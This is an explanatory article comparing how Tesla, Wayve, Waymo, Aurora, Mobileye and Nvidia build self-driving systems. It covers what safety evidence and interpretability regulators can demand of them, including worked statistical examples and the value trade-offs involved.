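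This approval does not allow Tesla to operate cars without a driver. To do that under Regulation 185, Tesla would have to show that the car is safe when no driver corrects it. The 24 million supervised kilometres would be only limited evidence of this, because they show how often the car crashed with a driver supervising it. To estimate what the network would have done alone, Tesla would need a record of every takeover and a way to judge which ones prevented a crash.

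## Where do researchers and companies divide?

Tesla, Wayve, Waymo, Aurora, Mobileye and Nvidia all rely on large neural networks. They disagree about how much structure engineers should impose on a network and how much of its inner workings an outsider needs to check, and each company's position suits the products it sells.

### Tesla and Wayve: the networks are not closed

Alex Kendall is chief executive of Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's late 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said it was probably reasonable five or ten years ago to call end-to-end learning uninterpretable, but that engineers now have good tools for studying how these systems reason. He also thinks it naive to expect that anyone could trace an outcome to one line of code in a complex intelligent machine.

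He disputes two of the critics' premises. The first is that nobody can find a fault inside an end-to-end model. Published tools have found single faults, such as an ignored rear camera, which partly supports him, but they don't explain any driving model as a whole. The second premise is that an assessor must trace every behaviour to a part of the design. His case is stronger there, because the industry's newer standards don't require it.

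Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Wayve's customer Nissan, is less sure. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Akashi calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan plans to put the system in a van during the year ending March 2028, so Akashi has reason to want it to work.

Wayve wants to sell one network to many carmakers, and any hand-written part that engineers must adapt to each car or city makes that harder. Kendall says that hybrids of rules and learning often get the worst of both, or just add cost. But he also says that Wayve can't simply add data and hope the errors go away, and needs an architecture that supports a safety case. According to Shirouzu, the network produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. To help people inspect the car's driving, Wayve has publicly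 shown Lingo-1, which answers questions about it in words (Fortune, 2023), though, as with other written explanations, the answers may not reflect what actually caused the car's behavior.

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy made a similar argument in a February 2026 talk, saying that engineers can attach "probes" to the network to study whether it understands the world around it. He added that they can attach written reasoning during training and detach it when the network drives, because a car has no time to write everything out. A customer's car may therefore brake without producing the reasoning an investigator would want to see. Tesla could rerun the recording later with the extra outputs attached, but it would still have to show that the braking depended on them.

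Tesla has already sold more than a million cars with cameras and its own computer, and a rule requiring lidar or a readable modular design could leave it with a fleet that is very expensive to convert. Tesla also argues that existing rules don't fit its technology. *Article 39*, its evidence for the European exemption, lists the network first among the reasons, calling it incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". This is doubtful, because one of the limits Tesla wanted relaxed is on sideways acceleration, and that limit can apply to any car, however the car chooses its path.

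The same document reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than when people drive Teslas themselves with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, time of day or traffic density. Those omissions could matter a lot. Suppose the system and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in easy conditions and four in hard ones. If people use the system for trips that are 90% easy, and their own driving is only 50% easy, the rates are

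system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

people: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

and the system looks 48% safer. Since Tesla compares within each type of road, drivers would have to be this selective on the same kind of road, which makes so large an error less likely but doesn't exclude it.

### Aurora, Waymo and Mobileye: engineers need parts they can check

Aurora, which develops self-driving freight trucks, calls its approach "Verifiable AI". In *AI Transparency* (July 2024), its co-founder Drew Bagnell imagines a truck that fails to move off at a green light. With an undifferentiated network, he argues, engineers can only find more training data, retrain and hope the problem is fixed. Aurora's engineers can check whether the truck detected the light, got the colour right, or wrongly predicted that another driver was about to run a red light. They then gather data for the prediction that failed.

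Bagnell disputes the premise that an explanation adds nothing once a test exists. He argues that an explanation tells engineers what to repair and which test to run next. He also claims that checking predictions separately takes exponentially less data, which is true only if the predictions are independent. For example, a vehicle in the next lane can hide a traffic light, so a test of how the self-driving truck reads lights still has to cover some arrangements of traffic. But that test doesn't also have to vary what every hidden driver intends to do.

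He doesn't claim that the networks themselves are readable. In a footnote he compares them to a person who can say "I thought the light was red" but can't really say why, and he doesn't expect engineers to look arbitrarily deep into a statistical model.

Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2024), says in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that the company's truck learns most of its driving from experts, while engineers encode firm requirements such as stopping at red lights. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a network that only copies them may learn to do the same. Aurora later said that combining learning with written rules had helped it close its driverless safety case, according to The Robot Report. Urmson calls this the only safe and viable approach, but Aurora had spent seven years on it and so had an interest in that conclusion.

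Waymo's position is close to Aurora's, though its checks are less transparent than its slogan, "You can't build trust with a black box", implies. Waymo disclosed in August 2026 that the separate layer that checks each planned path is "AI-based". The layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, but it also uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. An assessor may therefore have to evaluate another trained network instead of a small program that can be read in full.

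The August post also describes an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving, and says that without a good one the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo had explained in December 2025 that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model has never learned what a fallen power cable looks like, the car might hit one, the simulator might never generate one and the Critic might not flag the mistake. Tesla has much the same problem, although its slogans are the opposite of Waymo's. In June 2026 Elluswamy said that Tesla can train its simulator on the same data as its driving network, and that each car has two chips running copies of the networks, which check each other. This check can catch a broken chip but not a gap in training, because both copies have the same gaps.

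Waymo has an obvious interest in a standard that rewards its long head start and its cars' extra sensors. It has also disclosed more than most companies about how it decides that a release is safe enough. It announced a paper on its criteria (Waymo, 2025), which gives outsiders something specific to criticise.

Two of Mobileye's leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), made a broader objection when Tesla was moving to end-to-end learning. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, they argued that the approach was insufficient because it could not meet three requirements: that society can see and influence how the car trades safety against usefulness, that engineers can fix a repeatable mistake at once without spoiling something else, and that failures are extremely rare. They also thought it unnecessary because smaller networks inside an engineered system could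 do the job. Mobileye sells such systems to carmakers, so Tesla and Wayve threaten its business.

Their point about rare failures is the most dated. They estimated from a demonstration by Elon Musk that Tesla's system failed about once an hour, and said that every tenfold improvement would be harder than the last. An American driver who averages 25 miles per hour is in a reported injury crash roughly once in 52,000 hours. Matching that rate would take nearly five tenfold improvements, although a failure in a demonstration is usually much milder than an injury crash. By 2026 Tesla was running some robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, so the approach had improved a great deal, though Tesla's published record doesn't show how far it still has to go. Their point about society having a say doesn't depend on the failure rate.

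### Nvidia sells the network and the check

Nvidia supplies chips and software to carmakers with different designs, and has invested in Wayve. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a product that pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. Turing Post, citing Nvidia's Ali Kani, describes it as a learned system running beside a "parallel classical safety stack". Nvidia therefore doesn't need to decide whether the driving model alone is good enough, and running both systems takes more of the computing power that Nvidia sells.

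Nvidia says its newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, writes reasons that give insight into its decisions, help engineers diagnose failures and feed into safety validation. But in Cercola and colleagues' experiments, the reasons written by the earlier Alpamayo-1.5 were poor predictors of what it would do. Nvidia would have to show that the newer model's reasons are better predictors before anyone relied on them as safety evidence.

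Nvidia also runs a laboratory that inspects how partners have integrated its safety products and issues certificates. The laboratory's accreditation by an American body provides some outside control, but its independence is limited because it certifies that carmakers have correctly installed Nvidia's own equipment.

| Company | Design | Safety evidence it offers | Stated view of interpretability |
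|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network from sensors to steering and acceleration | Crash rates with a supervising driver; replays in a learned simulator | Extra outputs let engineers trace a wrong action (2026) |
| Wayve | One network, with a safety subsystem, for many makes of car | Test drives in hundreds of cities | Good tools exist, and strict interpretability is a naive goal (2025) |
| Waymo | Several networks trained together, readable intermediate outputs, a separate checking layer | Crash record with no driver; simulation; published release criteria | Nobody can build trust with a black box (2026) |
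| Aurora | Learned parts with checkable predictions, plus encoded road rules | A driverless safety case; simulations of past fatal truck crashes | Engineers must be able to check predictions, but can't look arbitrarily deep (2024) |
| Mobileye | Learned parts inside an engineered system | Formal driving rules; calculations about redundant sensors | Regulators must be able to see and influence trade-offs (2023) |
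| Nvidia | A learned model that writes reasons, beside a conventional safety system | Simulation tests; outside assessments; its own inspection laboratory | Written reasons give insight into the model's decisions (undated) |

### Held-out tests and hazard lists

Researchers who train networks and engineers who certify machines learn different ways to evaluate a system. A machine-learning specialist sets aside part of the data, trains the network on the rest and then scores it on the part set aside. That score is good evidence of later performance if future cases resemble the held-out ones. A safety engineer starts from a list of ways the machine could hurt someone and asks, for each one, what prevents it and what evidence shows that the prevention works.

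Suppose a new network handles 9,990 of 10,000 held-out pedestrian crossings correctly, and the old one handled 9,980. A machine-learning researcher could report that the error rate had halved. A safety engineer would want to see the ten failures, because they could be unrelated or could all come from one serious hazard. If all ten involved children on scooters, and the test contained only twenty such children, the network failed on half of them.

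Safety engineers' methods have gaps as well. If nobody put scooters on the hazard list, they might appear only in the held-out recordings. A complete file of reviews and signatures shows that engineers followed a process, but not that the process prevents crashes. In *Software Safety: Why Is There No Consensus?* (2001), John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York complained that safety standards recommended quite different techniques, with little evidence of what the techniques achieved.

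For *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida collected opinions from specialists around an autumn 2025 conference in Vienna. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, called end-to-end learning "seductive" for carmakers because it needs less labelling and less code to get the first 90% of driving working, but "dangerous for safety". He said that if Waymo moved to an end-to-end system, its car would be a completely different vehicle, and any claim that the old safety record still applied would be suspect. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, expects end-to-end systems to malfunction more because a large undivided network has more shortcuts available.

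Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, thinks companies don't test enough, and wants anyone who claims that a car can do something to point to results that show it. Hinton or LeCun could share that complaint. Elluswamy, from the other camp, calls evaluation the hardest problem in self-driving. The two professions agree that testing is necessary but disagree about what a good score permits someone to conclude about situations that weren't in the test.

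A person's job doesn't determine their opinion either. Bagnell, a machine-learning researcher, wants parts that can be checked. Peter Schaefer, an executive at the chip maker Infineon, is convinced that end-to-end AI will lead to cars that need no supervision, but he also says that people can't trust its output blindly. Mathias Pillin of Bosch wants separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, with training that adapts the interfaces between them. When someone in the audience asked how interpretable those interfaces would be, he gave no clear answer. Even if a system has a separate planning block, engineers may not be able to interpret the numbers that reach it.

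### Interviews with practitioners

A few conference speakers can't show how common a view is. For a more systematic study, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Khan Mohammad Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies. The practitioners had trouble specifying requirements in advance, breaking them down and tracing them, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had predicted from reading the standard. But the study concerned perception, where engineers can at least say what the output should be.

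Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), which covers many industries. They found that most organisations using explanations gave them to their own engineers for debugging, and seldom to the people the model affected. Tesla's and Aurora's accounts fit that pattern.

Neither study measured what share of machine-learning specialists or safety engineers would approve an opaque driving model. A useful survey would describe the same car and test record to both groups, vary only whether the network was readable, and ask each person how many more test miles they would want.

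### Readable models or better microscopes

Interpretability researchers also disagree with each other. Some follow Rudin in wanting developers to build models that people can understand. Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, defends this approach for language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and denies that interpretability makes models less capable. Its team trained models with interpretability as a constraint from the start, across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports that the internal representations matched human concepts better as the models grew. This is encouraging, but it is a company's account of its own product, and it covers language models, which don't have to make driving decisions such as when to brake.

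Other researchers study existing opaque models, and they differ in how much they try to understand. Ambitious researchers want to work out the network's whole mechanism, while pragmatic ones pick a task, such as detecting a particular fault, and use whatever method works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards the pragmatic approach in March 2025, when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In its tests on language models, a much simpler detector had been better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests.

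*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to examine neural networks. An assistant would have to predict what happens when researchers change a network's internals, or find the units to switch off to stop a given behaviour. In a car, it might predict how much later the planner would brake if engineers suppressed one feature, which they could then test. The assistant would probably be opaque too, so engineers would be trusting it for its test record, the same grounds on which Hinton asks regulators to trust the car.

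Readable designs can help regulators only with future models, while tools for examining opaque models could help with the million or more cars already using them.

### Disputes that an experiment could settle

Whether readable designs drive worse is a factual question. The CARLA result that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report doesn't settle it, because the models they compared differed in many other ways. A fair test would train two models on the same data with the same computing budget, one with a readable stage and one without, and run both through the same closed-loop encounters. The number of encounters each model needs is about

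n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two crash rates, for a test with 5% false alarms and 80% power. To tell a crash rate of 1.2% from one of 1.0%, each model would need about 43,000 encounters. A large company could simulate that many. Comparing Waymo's crash record with Tesla's wouldn't answer the question, because the two also differ in sensors, maps and supervision.

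Waymo could also test Kendall's doubts about hybrids by replaying every plan its checking layer rejected and counting how many would have caused a crash and how many were rejected needlessly. If most were rejected needlessly, Kendall is right about Waymo's hybrid.

The two sides also disagree about repairs. Urmson predicts that every fix to a pure end-to-end system will cause another fault. Elluswamy says a single large network avoids this problem because engineers can train it on all the difficult cases together. Each company could provide evidence without revealing any model weights by rerunning all its old tests after every update and publishing the share of previously passed cases that now fail.

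The evidence doesn't yet show which design is safer. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop but he wouldn't call either technology safer.

### Disputes about what people value

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask how fast a car should drive down a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child might run out. Driving down a 300-metre street takes 36 seconds at 30 km/h and 54 seconds at 20 km/h. With half a second to react and firm braking, the car stops in about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h and 4.7 metres from 20 km/h. If a child appears six metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at about 23 km/h. Engineers can't determine from these calculations alone whether saving 18 seconds is worth the risk.

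Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want society to influence that choice through regulators, while Elluswamy would let the network learn it. In an October 2025 post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that robots pick up values "aligned with what humans value" when they train on data from people. But people don't always drive in ways they would defend, and the child's parents may value something else. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States to remove a function that let them roll slowly through some stop signs, as many people do.

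Speed limits raise the same issue. Tesla asked for permission to exceed them when the surrounding traffic does. It studied 708 European samples of its system driving over the detected limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. These figures measure whether the car fits in with traffic, so a resident who wants drivers to obey the limit could accept them all and still object to the permission.

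People who agree on a crash rate can also disagree about whether it is low enough. Waymo releases an update once it finds no "unreasonable risk". Statistics can be used to estimate the risk, but somebody has to decide how much is reasonable, and some of that risk falls on people other than the passengers who benefit.

Another question is what a company owes someone its car has injured. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations of the decisions institutions make about them, so that they can look after their interests and hold others to account. She is writing about institutions such as employers, but an injured pedestrian has a similar need when seeking compensation or trying to find out whether the company ignored a warning.

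She might want to know what caused the car to move as it did, which an opaque network may not reveal. She might also want the company to justify its decision by explaining what it knew about this kind of failure, what it tested, and why it released the car anyway. The company can do that without being able to read its network, so opacity is a poor reason to refuse.

People who still insist on knowing why a car crashed can be asked how many extra deaths they would accept in order to know. Suppose an opaque fleet would kill 40 people a year and a readable one 44. Those who choose the readable fleet think victims are owed a reason even if four more people die each year, and crash statistics will not change their minds. If they choose the opaque fleet instead, they mainly wanted explanations as a way to make cars safer, and better tests might satisfy them.
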